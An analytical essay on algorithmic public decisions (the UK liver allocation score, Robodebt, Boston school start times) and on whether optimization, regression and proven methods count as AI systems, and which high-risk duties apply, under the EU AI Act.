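In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why this limit works against the young. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 36 extra years and the older one 11. But under the five-year limit, the younger patient scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the older patient scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

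The limit also makes the first half of the formula nearly useless. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the limit is around 4.5 years for almost every group. The score therefore mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a liver. Ranking them this way can save both patients if another liver arrives for the 30-year-old within four years. But it is not what the score was supposed to measure, and a younger patient who keeps being outscored may wait too long. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

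*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score had redirected livers from younger to older patients, but had also evened out death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. Health service figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* show that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, but agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that the gap has since widened.

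The formula comes from Cox regression, a standard method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk of death. Fitting such a model is an optimization problem in which any local optimum is also the best overall, so a computer can prove that no other coefficients fit the data better. It can also prove that the software calculates every score correctly and offers each liver to the patient at the top of the list. With enough patient records, statisticians could attach a conformal guarantee to the survival predictions. The 30-year-old would still score 1 even if all of these guarantees held.

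The formula's second fault was that it predicted a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers based on the score. The developers had fitted separate models to the records of patients with and without cancer, so the error was hard to see in either set of coefficients. It became obvious only when researchers ran the same patients' data through both models.

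The developers had chosen a five-year period because the data for it were readily available. A patient group pointed out the age problem through official channels in 2015, three years before launch. The wider public heard about it in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found a surgeon's online calculator and tried the score herself.

An evaluation of the score's first two years, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list had fallen and survival after transplants had not worsened. It also included a commitment to investigate signs that some patients were losing out. In 2022 the health service revised the score to correct the treatment of cancer patients, but it kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting data over a longer period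 or adding a constraint on how livers are distributed across age groups. They don't think the service should necessarily abandon the score.

### Would AI rules have helped?

One could reply that these were failures of policy or law, not of algorithms. Ito co-signed a newspaper article headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked". Robodebt broke a law that had nothing to do with computers, and ministers could have ordered clerks to do the same division by hand. The five-year limit was a medical and ethical choice. On this view, AI-specific rules are the wrong remedy and might not have applied anyway. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", and one reader of Narayanan and colleagues complained that calling Cox regression "AI" is misleading.

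Automation still mattered, even though the reply is right about where the mistakes lay. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Clerks could have done the division, but doing it fifty times as often would have required a much larger budget, and some of them would probably have noticed that the results were wrong.

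The reply is also a poor argument for an exemption. If the mistakes lie in the objective, a proof that the algorithm ran correctly is no reason to drop duties that make people examine the objective. To assess whether such duties would have worked, the table compares four of them with what happened. All four are common in AI laws and appear in some form in the EU's AI Act.

| Duty | Boston | Robodebt | Liver score |
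|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The district compared start times by race but underestimated the disruption to families | The department consulted no outside welfare groups | A patient group criticized the five-year limit in 2015, but it stayed |
| Notice and explanation | 17 meetings failed to make clear how start times would change | Letters gave no warning of averaging, and debt notices did not explain the sums | Meredith discovered the score by accident, and officials told her she wouldn't understand it |
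| Human review | Officials could withdraw the plan, but families had no procedure for contesting one school's time | Staff no longer checked most cases | Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal |
| Monitoring | The timetable never took effect | The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilots | The service tracked deaths and survival but left the age effect in place |

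Human review would have made the biggest difference to Robodebt, because one call to an employer could show that a person had stopped working in December. It is less useful in liver allocation, where a doctor who overrides the score for one patient takes the liver away from another, whom the doctor may never have met. Younger patients needed a review of the rule itself, and the obvious way to prompt one is to monitor who receives livers by age. Monitoring total deaths could not reveal the problem, because total deaths were falling.

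Notice worked in Boston, where the plan was dropped about two weeks after families saw their own schools' start times. Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review that if families had been given tools to explore the trade-offs earlier, the resulting plan might have put more weight on stability and been somewhat less equitable. In Australia, a clear explanation of averaging would have let many people spot the error, since they knew when they had worked. But it would not have reached everyone. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact at all, and many letters went to old addresses.

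An impact assessment is the least certain remedy. The Australian government already had a legal warning, which officials kept out of the Cabinet proposal, and the UK health service already had the patient group's objection. An assessment might have added little in either case unless somebody outside the project could demand an answer. Outside bodies can fail too, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes in the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), how Australia's ombudsman, privacy regulator and appeals tribunal did nothing to hinder Robodebt.

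The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that do not depend on whether a system counts as AI. It called for a legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability as well as technical quality. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, though iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports only a commitment to consider the framework and the audit body. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

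Formal methods could have helped if someone had specified the right property to check. If an engineer had specified that a person who reports every fortnight's income truthfully never owes a debt, a verifier would have rejected Robodebt's formula and returned a counterexample much like the worker with A$26,000. If the liver score's developers had required that adding cancer to a patient's record never increases predicted survival, a verifier could have found the fault before launch. For Boston, a solver could have searched for a timetable that moves no school by more than an hour, and might have proved that none fits the budget. These properties had to come from people. Government lawyers, patients and parents knew what mattered, but in each case the people in charge listened too late or not at all.

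## Whether a proven method is an AI system under EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Its other duties apply only to *AI systems*, so a program that does not meet that definition is already exempt from them, with or without a proof. The *provider*, the company or authority that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, must first decide whether the system meets the definition. For most software the answer makes no difference, because most AI systems carry no duties under the Act. It matters in sensitive uses such as credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk.

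### From a list of techniques to the capability to infer

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act defined AI by technique. Software was AI if it could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives and its developers had used a method listed in Annex I. The list, reproduced in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2023), covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods". Under this definition, the cardiology department's solver was clearly AI, and a queueing model probably was too.

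Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a data scientist's blog post, welcomes the breadth of the list. It argues that "AI" is a marketing term, and that leaving optimization out would have let anyone who sells an optimizer as "AI" escape the law. Boone was more critical, warning that the definition could cover traditional software and hold back innovation, and that the Commission could have changed the list without new legislation.

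In November 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the list. Its draft required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and the definition no longer included statistics and optimization. The Council said it wanted to separate AI from "more classical software systems".

The final definition, in Article 3(1), lists no techniques. An AI system is a machine-based system that can operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and has explicit or implicit objectives. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This capability to infer separates AI from ordinary software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than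 80 regulatory and policy documents and found that most definitions of this kind derive from the OECD's, whose revisions made them more ambiguous.

Recital 12, one of the introductory notes that explain the Act's articles, is supposed to clarify the definition. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but includes methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded or from a symbolic description of the problem. A mixed-integer program fits both descriptions, because people write every rule in it and it represents the task in symbols. The legal blog Data Protection Report describes the recital as contradictory, since people also write the rules of expert systems, which reason from encoded knowledge.

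### What the Commission's guidelines include and exclude

The European Commission published the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The guidelines break the definition into seven elements, and a rota solver easily satisfies six of them, leaving only inference in question. The solver runs on a machine. It produces a rota without anyone controlling each step, which is enough for autonomy even if a secretary types in the data. Adaptiveness is optional. The solver's objective is explicit, and the guidelines' examples of explicit objectives include "the optimisation of some cost function". The rota is a recommendation or a decision, and it affects when people work.

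Paragraph 39 of the guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, along with expert systems and deductive engines. The guidelines thus reintroduce words that the Council had removed from the definition. Under this paragraph, a solver uses an AI technique.

Paragraphs 42 to 45 of the guidelines exclude systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that speed up or approximate established methods. The exclusion covers even some systems that use machine learning, such as a weather model in which a learned component approximates turbulence, or a satellite system that predicts network traffic to allocate bandwidth. The guidelines justify this on the grounds that long use suggests a method is only "basic data processing", that the learned component should perform about as well as established methods, and that any self-adjustment should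 improve the computation without changing how the system makes decisions.

Paragraphs 46 to 51 exclude three more groups:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions written by people, as when a database lists everyone who bought a product last month.
- Classical heuristics apply predefined rules to find approximate solutions, as in a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches.
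- Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

None of these tests requires a proof, and in one respect they favor methods without one. A chess program that searched every line to the end could prove its move was the best. Real programs stop early and rely on an approximate score, so they lose that guarantee, but the guidelines place them outside the definition of an AI system. The list of AI techniques, however, includes search and optimization, which often come with a guarantee.

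A proof could still serve as evidence that a learned component performs as well as an established method, but only if it proves the relevant property. The learned branching rules that Zhang and colleagues tested fit the exclusion well because they speed up a solver and leave its bounds valid. On the artificial problems that Cheng and Basu constructed, the bounds would be just as valid, but a learned rule could need exponentially more work, which would not be comparable performance.

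The examples are also hard to reconcile. The guidelines place machine learning that forecasts traffic for a satellite outside the definition, but describe systems that forecast energy consumption with machine learning as AI. If a hospital feeds a learned forecast of patient numbers into a rota solver, it could cite the satellite example to argue that its system is outside the definition, and a regulator could cite the energy example to argue the opposite. The Commission adds that it is impossible to list exhaustively which systems fall inside or outside the definition, so a provider can't settle the question just by naming its algorithm.

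### The dispute over logistic regression

*Logistic regression* estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a borrower's default, from a weighted sum of facts about the case:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact such as the borrower's income, and a computer chooses b and the weights w that best fit data on past loans. Lenders use the method widely. If it does not count as AI, a lender that scores applicants with it avoids the Act's high-risk duties, but a competitor that uses a neural network for the same task must meet them. The law firm William Fry notes that an AI system that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

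Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. Paragraph 42 of the published text gives regression as an example of an established optimization method. According to that paragraph, such models "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

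Data Protection Report expected banks and insurers to welcome paragraph 42 but warned that authorities and courts might not follow it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) denies that the paragraph exempts banks and insurers at all. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 excludes regression only when people use it to improve an optimization. On ICCL's reading, a system that uses regression to decide who is eligible for a public benefit adjusts a decision-making model, which paragraph 45 distinguishes from improving computation. ICCL also argues that how long people have used a method is irrelevant, and finds it strange to exclude machine learning because of its performance.

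ICCL's reading fits the recital better, because a model whose weights come from past loans has learned from data. Taken literally, though, it would oddly put a neural network that quickly approximates a logistic regression outside the definition and the regression itself inside.

### The Fraunhofer scale and two credit scorecards

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), a paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, offers a scale for such cases. The scale measures how far data, rather than people, determine the way a system turns inputs into outputs.

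| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people specify everything | Hard-coded rules, averages, counts |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | A choice among alternatives that people listed | Automatic selection of input variables |
| 3a | An explicit structure, such as a set of rules | Decision trees |
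| 3b | An implicit structure, such as similarity between cases | Nearest-neighbor methods |
| 4 | The features that represent the input | Deep neural networks, large language models |

To show how the scale works, Poretschkin and Naeven built two *credit scorecards*, which score applicants by adding up points for facts such as income. Both use the same public data on 150,000 borrowers and leave out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons. Both also end in a logistic regression, so a provider that looked only at the final model would classify the scorecards the same way.

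The work starts with *binning*, which divides each variable into ranges. Every range must contain at least 5% of borrowers, and the risk of default should generally move in one direction from range to range. Each range then receives a *weight of evidence*:

WoE = ln(share of all non-defaulters in the range / share of all defaulters in the range)

In one trial binning, people with a monthly income of up to 2,692 made up 13.1% of non-defaulters and 17.6% of defaulters. Their weight of evidence was ln(13.1 / 17.6), or about −0.30, where a negative value indicates above-average risk. The regression combines these values, and a final step converts the result into points. Each additional 20 points doubles the odds that the borrower will not default.

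In the semi-automated version, a decision tree sets the ranges. It picks the cut that best separates defaulters from other borrowers, measuring how mixed a group is by its *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each kind of borrower. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.72. A cut at an income of 3,000 leaves 16 defaulters among 40 lower earners and 4 among the other 60. The size-weighted average entropy of the two groups is 0.60, so the cut lowers entropy by 0.12. A cut that left 20% defaulters on each side would not lower it at all. The process repeats until no permitted cut lowers entropy enough.

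The two workflows differ as follows:

| Step | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ranges | A decision tree sets them (Level 3a) | People set them (Level 0) |
| Choosing the variables | An algorithm adds the most useful variable each time (Level 2) | People keep variables above a threshold of predictive value |
| Fitting the weights | Logistic regression (Level 1) | Logistic regression (Level 1) |
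| Whole workflow | Level 3a | Level 1 |

Poretschkin gives a workflow the level of its highest step, so the semi-automated scorecard is at Level 3a. According to the paper, Levels 3 and 4 clearly have the capability to infer and Level 0 clearly does not. Levels 1 and 2 are uncertain. If paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes regression, Level 1 is outside the definition and Level 2 is borderline. But one could also argue that fitted weights are already "derived" from data, which would put Level 1 inside the definition. The drafting history does not settle this, because the Council's 2022 draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique but the final Act does not mention it.

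Only the semi-automated scorecard is clearly an AI system under EU law, but an applicant would hardly notice the difference between it and the manual one. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the semi-automated card ranks them correctly 85.2% of the time and the manual card 85.0%. A borrower who has been 30 to 59 days late at least twice scores lower than one who never has, by 36 points on the semi-automated card and 37 on the manual card. On both cards, that gap means the odds of not defaulting are lower by a factor of about 3.5.

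This makes the classification easy to manipulate. Poretschkin argues that merging two of the tree's ranges leaves the workflow at Level 3a, while replacing all its cut points with human ones removes the capability to infer. A lender could look at the tree's cut points, choose similar round numbers and describe the work as manual. Even the paper's manual scorecard relies heavily on data. Its designers repeatedly adjusted the ranges to raise a measure of predictive value, much as the tree does, and then kept every variable that reached 0.02 on that measure. A computer could apply that threshold just as well, so this selection step arguably belongs at Level 2.

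The boundary between Levels 2 and 3a depends partly on how many results are possible. If a tree may cut a range from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers, a single cut has 99 possible positions, which people could list in advance. Five cuts have more than 71 million possible combinations, so in practice the result is constructed from the data.

A proof does not move a system up or down this scale. Logistic regression stays at Level 1 even if a computer proves that no other weights fit the loan data better. The scorecard would stay at Level 3a even if a solver found the provably best cut points, because the data would still determine them. A neural network with a conformal guarantee is still at Level 4. A low level also does not mean low risk. Robodebt's division belongs at Level 0, and a survival formula like the UK's liver score is probably at Level 1 if people chose its variables, so a law that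 began at Level 2 would have covered neither.

### Courts have not settled the definition

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 3(1). Its first cases on the AI Act come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes one in which a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argues that the Act covers the company's automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court's 17 questions (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025) mostly concern consumer law and the right to an explanation under Article 86, and none concerns the definition of an AI system.

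The same dispute produced another set of questions, which the Court of Justice rejected in December 2025 because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

A dispute between two insurers bears more directly on the definition of an AI system. It involves software that simulates a road accident from data entered by an expert, as MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and reproduces the Bulgarian court's ten questions. The court asks, among other things, whether a program that "generates automated outcomes" for a court's expert is a high-risk AI system.

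A full answer would have to address whether such a simulation is AI. But the Court may avoid the issue, because the relevant entry on the high-risk list covers systems for judicial authorities, and EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) expects neither Bulgarian case to succeed under Article 86 for now. The November opinion by Advocate General Szpunar (2026) in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* deals with Google's Gemini chatbot but concerns copyright.

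The Commission has not changed its position either. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, repeat Article 3(1) and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for its meaning. They also note that amendments to the Act have postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring until December 2027.

### A scheduler, a queueing model and a rule engine

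Until a court rules, providers have to make their own assessment, and authorities may disagree with it. Data Protection Report, a blog, advises them to start with how the tool is used, and to examine whether it is an AI system if it could fall under the high-risk or transparency rules. If the Act might prohibit the practice, the blog recommends focusing on the prohibition instead, since such a practice is likely to break other laws anyway.

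**A mixed-integer scheduler.** The main argument for calling the cardiology department's scheduler AI is that paragraph 39 names its method. The solver works out a rota from the constraints and the objective, without instructions for how to build it. The guidelines also cite ISO/IEC 22989, a standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. A solver's proof that no rota can score higher fits this definition.

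The case against calling a solver an AI system is that people wrote every rule, the objective and the search procedure, and none of them came from training data. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written before the guidelines, emphasizes that an AI system must infer *how* to generate its outputs. Hermanns and colleagues do not consider a compiler AI, because it performs very complicated steps but does not infer how to perform them. They treat a program that decides asylum cases directly from human-defined rules the same way. A logic-based program that first inferred a method for deciding the cases would be AI, but they doubt that one can exist. On this view, a solver resembles the compiler because it applies the same branching and bounding procedure to every rota.

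The drafting history also supports excluding the scheduler, because the Council deliberately narrowed the definition of an AI system and dropped optimization from it. And if a learned approximation of an established optimization method is outside the definition, the method itself presumably should be too.

These are good arguments, but the only passage in the guidelines that mentions the method by name treats it as an AI technique. A vendor whose scheduler has a high-risk use would be unwise to assume the scheduler is exempt. Switching to a verification tool such as Z3 would not help, because paragraph 39 also lists deductive engines. The size of the optimality gap does not affect the arguments on either side.

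**A queueing model** is easier to classify. People chose the formula, and past data supply only the average arrival rate and service time. The guidelines exclude systems that predict an average from past data, and one of their examples, predicting how long a customer-support team needs to resolve a request, is very close to a queueing problem. Queueing formulas also meet the test of long use, because they are older than electronic computers.

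The model is probably outside the definition when used alone. The case for including it is that it does more than report an average. It also predicts how waits would grow if more patients came, and a hospital might change its staffing because of such a prediction. Anyone who counts fitting a single number to data as inference would also have to include the model. At the Chinese blood center, its results feed an integer program that draws up the rota, so the provider would have to assess the two together and would face the same uncertainty as with the scheduler.

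Suppose a benefits office uses a program that applies the benefit rules to each claim and has been proven to match its specification. If the program only evaluates a fixed formula, it is at Level 0, and both the recital and the exclusion for basic data processing apply. Hermanns and colleagues would exclude it even if the rules were complex and the stakes high.

They also report the opposing view of the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that complex rule-based systems can be as opaque as other AI, so the Act's purpose supports including them. Paragraph 39 gives this view some support because it covers expert systems and programs that chain rules together to reach a conclusion. Data Protection Report concludes that the guidelines seem to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, even if people wrote them all, but don't clarify where the line is. It is therefore unclear whether an engine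 that chains hundreds of eligibility rules would be included.

A proof may help the provider here because it shows that every output follows from the written specification. If people wrote that specification, the proof is evidence that the recital's exclusion applies. But the exclusion depends on where the rules came from, which the proof cannot show. For example, a lender could type the decision tree's cut points into a verified program as ordinary rules. The program would calculate every score correctly, but the scorecard would still be at Level 3a.

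## Which EU high-risk duties a proof can meet

Suppose an authority decides that the hospital's rota software is an AI system. The AI Act's main duties apply only if the software is also a *high-risk AI system*. According to the European Commission, it can qualify if it is a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. It can also qualify if the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. According to the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, high-risk uses include credit scoring and the management of workers.

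According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission treats shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk. The Act's wording covers software that allocates tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits. A vendor might argue that a rota based only on contract hours falls outside that wording. That argument is much weaker if the software keeps certain physicians off certain duties for health reasons.

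### The duties one by one

Most of the duties fall on the provider, and some on the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. The table applies to a formal guarantee of the usual form, with assumptions A, a property P and a permitted chance of failure δ.

| Duty | Does a proof meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Helps | It can rule out a hazard that someone has identified, but it cannot find the others |
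| Data governance (Article 10) | Irrelevant | The duty concerns the quality of data, which a proof takes as given |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Helps | The provider must write down the specification and assumptions anyway |
| Logging (Article 12) | Irrelevant | Logs record what happened in use |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Helps | A, P and δ describe the system's performance and its limits precisely |
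| Human oversight (Article 14) | Mostly irrelevant | People must be able to override the system however good its results are |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Satisfies part of it | This works if P is what the use requires and A holds |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Helps slightly | The assumptions show what to watch, but only measurement shows whether they hold |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. One of its recitals lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behavior, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. This list suggests that a proof should count mainly toward accuracy and robustness, though how much it counts depends on what the provider has proved.

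**Accuracy.** Article 15 requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose. Accuracy has no obvious meaning for a rota, because there is no true rota to compare it with. The optimality gap is the nearest substitute, but the cardiology department's rotas had small gaps and still left duties unassigned. Declaring only the gap therefore doesn't show that the software is good enough for a ward, so a provider should also report the share of duties filled.

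A diagnostic tool with a conformal guarantee is in a better position, because coverage measures how often its predicted ranges contain the true value. But Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. The kidney models calibrated in Vellore fell far below their coverage target on patients from Boston. The guarantee depends on conditions staying stable, and the provider has to show that they do.

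**Robustness** includes resilience to errors in the input. The solver's bound does not address such errors, but a separate proof can. Take again the ten physicians who share 30 night duties, and suppose the tenth works a fraction e of full time. Their targets are

tenth physician: 30e / (9 + e)

each of the others: 30 / (9 + e)

If the secretary records e as 1 instead of 0.5, the tenth physician's target nearly doubles and everyone else's falls by about 5%. The first formula only rises with e and the second only falls, which proves that no other mistake between 0.5 and 1 can have a larger effect. An easy remedy would be to have physicians confirm their own hours before each run.

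Article 15 also covers cybersecurity. Proofs like those for seL4 rule out whole classes of attack, but not attacks that use a stolen password. Under the AI Act, systems that meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements.

**Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. A proof can help with some of this. If one hazard is a physician working two nights without rest, an explicit constraint excludes it from every rota the solver returns. Gaps and coverage also make good thresholds. For example, a provider could set a maximum gap of 5% and specify what happens when the solver exceeds it. But a proof that Robodebt's arithmetic was correct would not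 have identified the risk that some people's earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight.

**Data governance.** Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, but for systems developed without training a model, it applies them "only to the testing data sets". Classical methods get substantial relief because they involve no training, not because of their proofs. A handwritten heuristic with no guarantee also qualifies, but a neural network with a conformal guarantee does not. If the hospital feeds a learned forecast of patient numbers into its solver, the data behind the forecast must meet the full criteria. The secretary's error falls under a different duty, which makes deployers responsible for the relevance of the input data they control.

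**Documentation and transparency.** Proofs can help with documentation as well as accuracy. The technical documentation must explain the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is designed to optimize for. The provider of a solver has already written most of this down, because a solver needs an objective and constraints to run. In Boston, the documentation would have had to show how little weight the timetable software gave to stability. A list like seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* could be included almost unchanged. But much of the benefit comes from having a precise specification, which a provider can write without proving anything.

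Deployers must also receive instructions that state how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. For the cardiology rota, a ward manager could understand these instructions without knowing what a mixed-integer program is. They could state that every rota satisfies the mandatory rules as entered and scores within 3% of the best possible for the data entered, but that some duties may remain unassigned. They could add that neither guarantee covers a rota changed by hand.

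**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which describing it as "provably optimal" could make worse.

Still, the solver's ceiling can help the person in charge. Suppose no rota can score more than 1,000 and the solver's rota scores 975. A head nurse then swaps some duties, and the score falls to 950. The ceiling still holds if the data, rules and objective are unchanged. If the edited rota also meets every mandatory rule, the software can immediately report that it is at most 50 points below the best possible score, up from 25 for the solver's rota.

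**Logging and monitoring.** A proof can make a log more useful, though it does not create one. If the software stores each rota with its certificate, the data and any manual changes, an inspector can check months later whether the claimed bound was correct.

A proof's assumptions show which quantities to monitor. In the blood-draw clinic with a capacity of 10 patients an hour, the mean time in the system was 1 / (10 − λ) hours, where λ is the hourly arrival rate. If the clinic promises a mean of no more than two hours, λ must not exceed 9.5, so staff should count arrivals and act before the rate reaches that level. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

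### Who decides whether the proof is good enough

If a system follows a harmonized standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A formal guarantee triggers this *presumption of conformity* only if such a standard accepts it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. For now, the provider has to explain in its own documentation why a proof meets part of Article 15.

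For most uses listed in Annex III, no outside body checks that explanation before release. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list for which assessment bodies must be designated. A vendor of rota software would therefore judge its own proof, though an authority might examine it later.

Medical devices and other regulated products often do need an outside assessment. The Omnibus amends the Act to list technologies for which assessment bodies can be designated, and one entry includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The list doesn't define AI, but it will make it harder for a vendor to argue that optimization can never be AI.

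The Omnibus also adds Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties for AI in regulated products if the safety law for those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by August 2, 2027. A legislator could do the same for proofs by listing the duties that each kind of proof can replace. At present, only another EU law can replace a duty in this way.

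### The exception for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use appears in Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions, which the law firm note PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* lists:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
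- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers.

Freshfields, another law firm, gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. None of the four conditions concerns the system's reliability, so the same solver can be high-risk in one role and exempt in another. If the solver draws up the rota, it performs the task that puts it on the list. If a head nurse draws up the rota and the solver only flags missing rest periods and reports how far the rota's score is from the best possible, the provider could argue that the solver improves a completed human activity. But Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises providers to interpret the exceptions narrowly.

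Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", so having a planner approve each rota doesn't change the system's classification. The Commission would also assess AI components together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so providers couldn't avoid the classification by splitting such a system into parts. Even a tool that only turns nurses' emailed wishes into a table might lose its exemption if that table influences the rota.

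The exception never applies to systems that profile people. In EU data protection law, *profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A solver that applies recorded qualifications arguably doesn't evaluate anyone. If the hospital adds a model that predicts which nurses will call in sick, the system profiles people, and the provider can no longer rely on Article 6(3). The solver's bound would still be valid, but neither it nor a conformal guarantee for the sickness predictions would restore the exception.

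Providers that use the exception must still document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council kept it and only simplified the procedure.

Vendors of general-purpose solvers face a different difficulty, because classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which includes what the provider writes in its manuals and advertising. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a broadly marketed AI system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material shows the system scheduling staff. If solvers count as AI systems, this could affect a company that advertises one solver for everything from truck routes to hospital shifts.

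A company that supplies a solver as a component of someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help needed to comply. That information could include rounding tolerances and known bugs. This requirement does not apply to tools available to the public under a free and open-source license.

### Optimization and the new meaning of "safety component"

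Article 6(3) applies only to the uses in Annex III. For software inside regulated products, the classification often depends on whether the software is a *safety component*. The old definition covered any component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, but it didn't define "safety function". The European Parliament and Council thought this could classify too many systems as high-risk. Under the new Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if the provider intends it "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", and risks to property count too.

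The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation" and a few similar purposes, such as convenience and quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

The "performance optimisation" exclusion depends on what the software is for and what happens if it fails, so it isn't the exemption that supporters of proven methods want. A neural network that saves energy in a washing machine could qualify without any proof. A controller whose failure could injure someone would not qualify, even if it were provably optimal.

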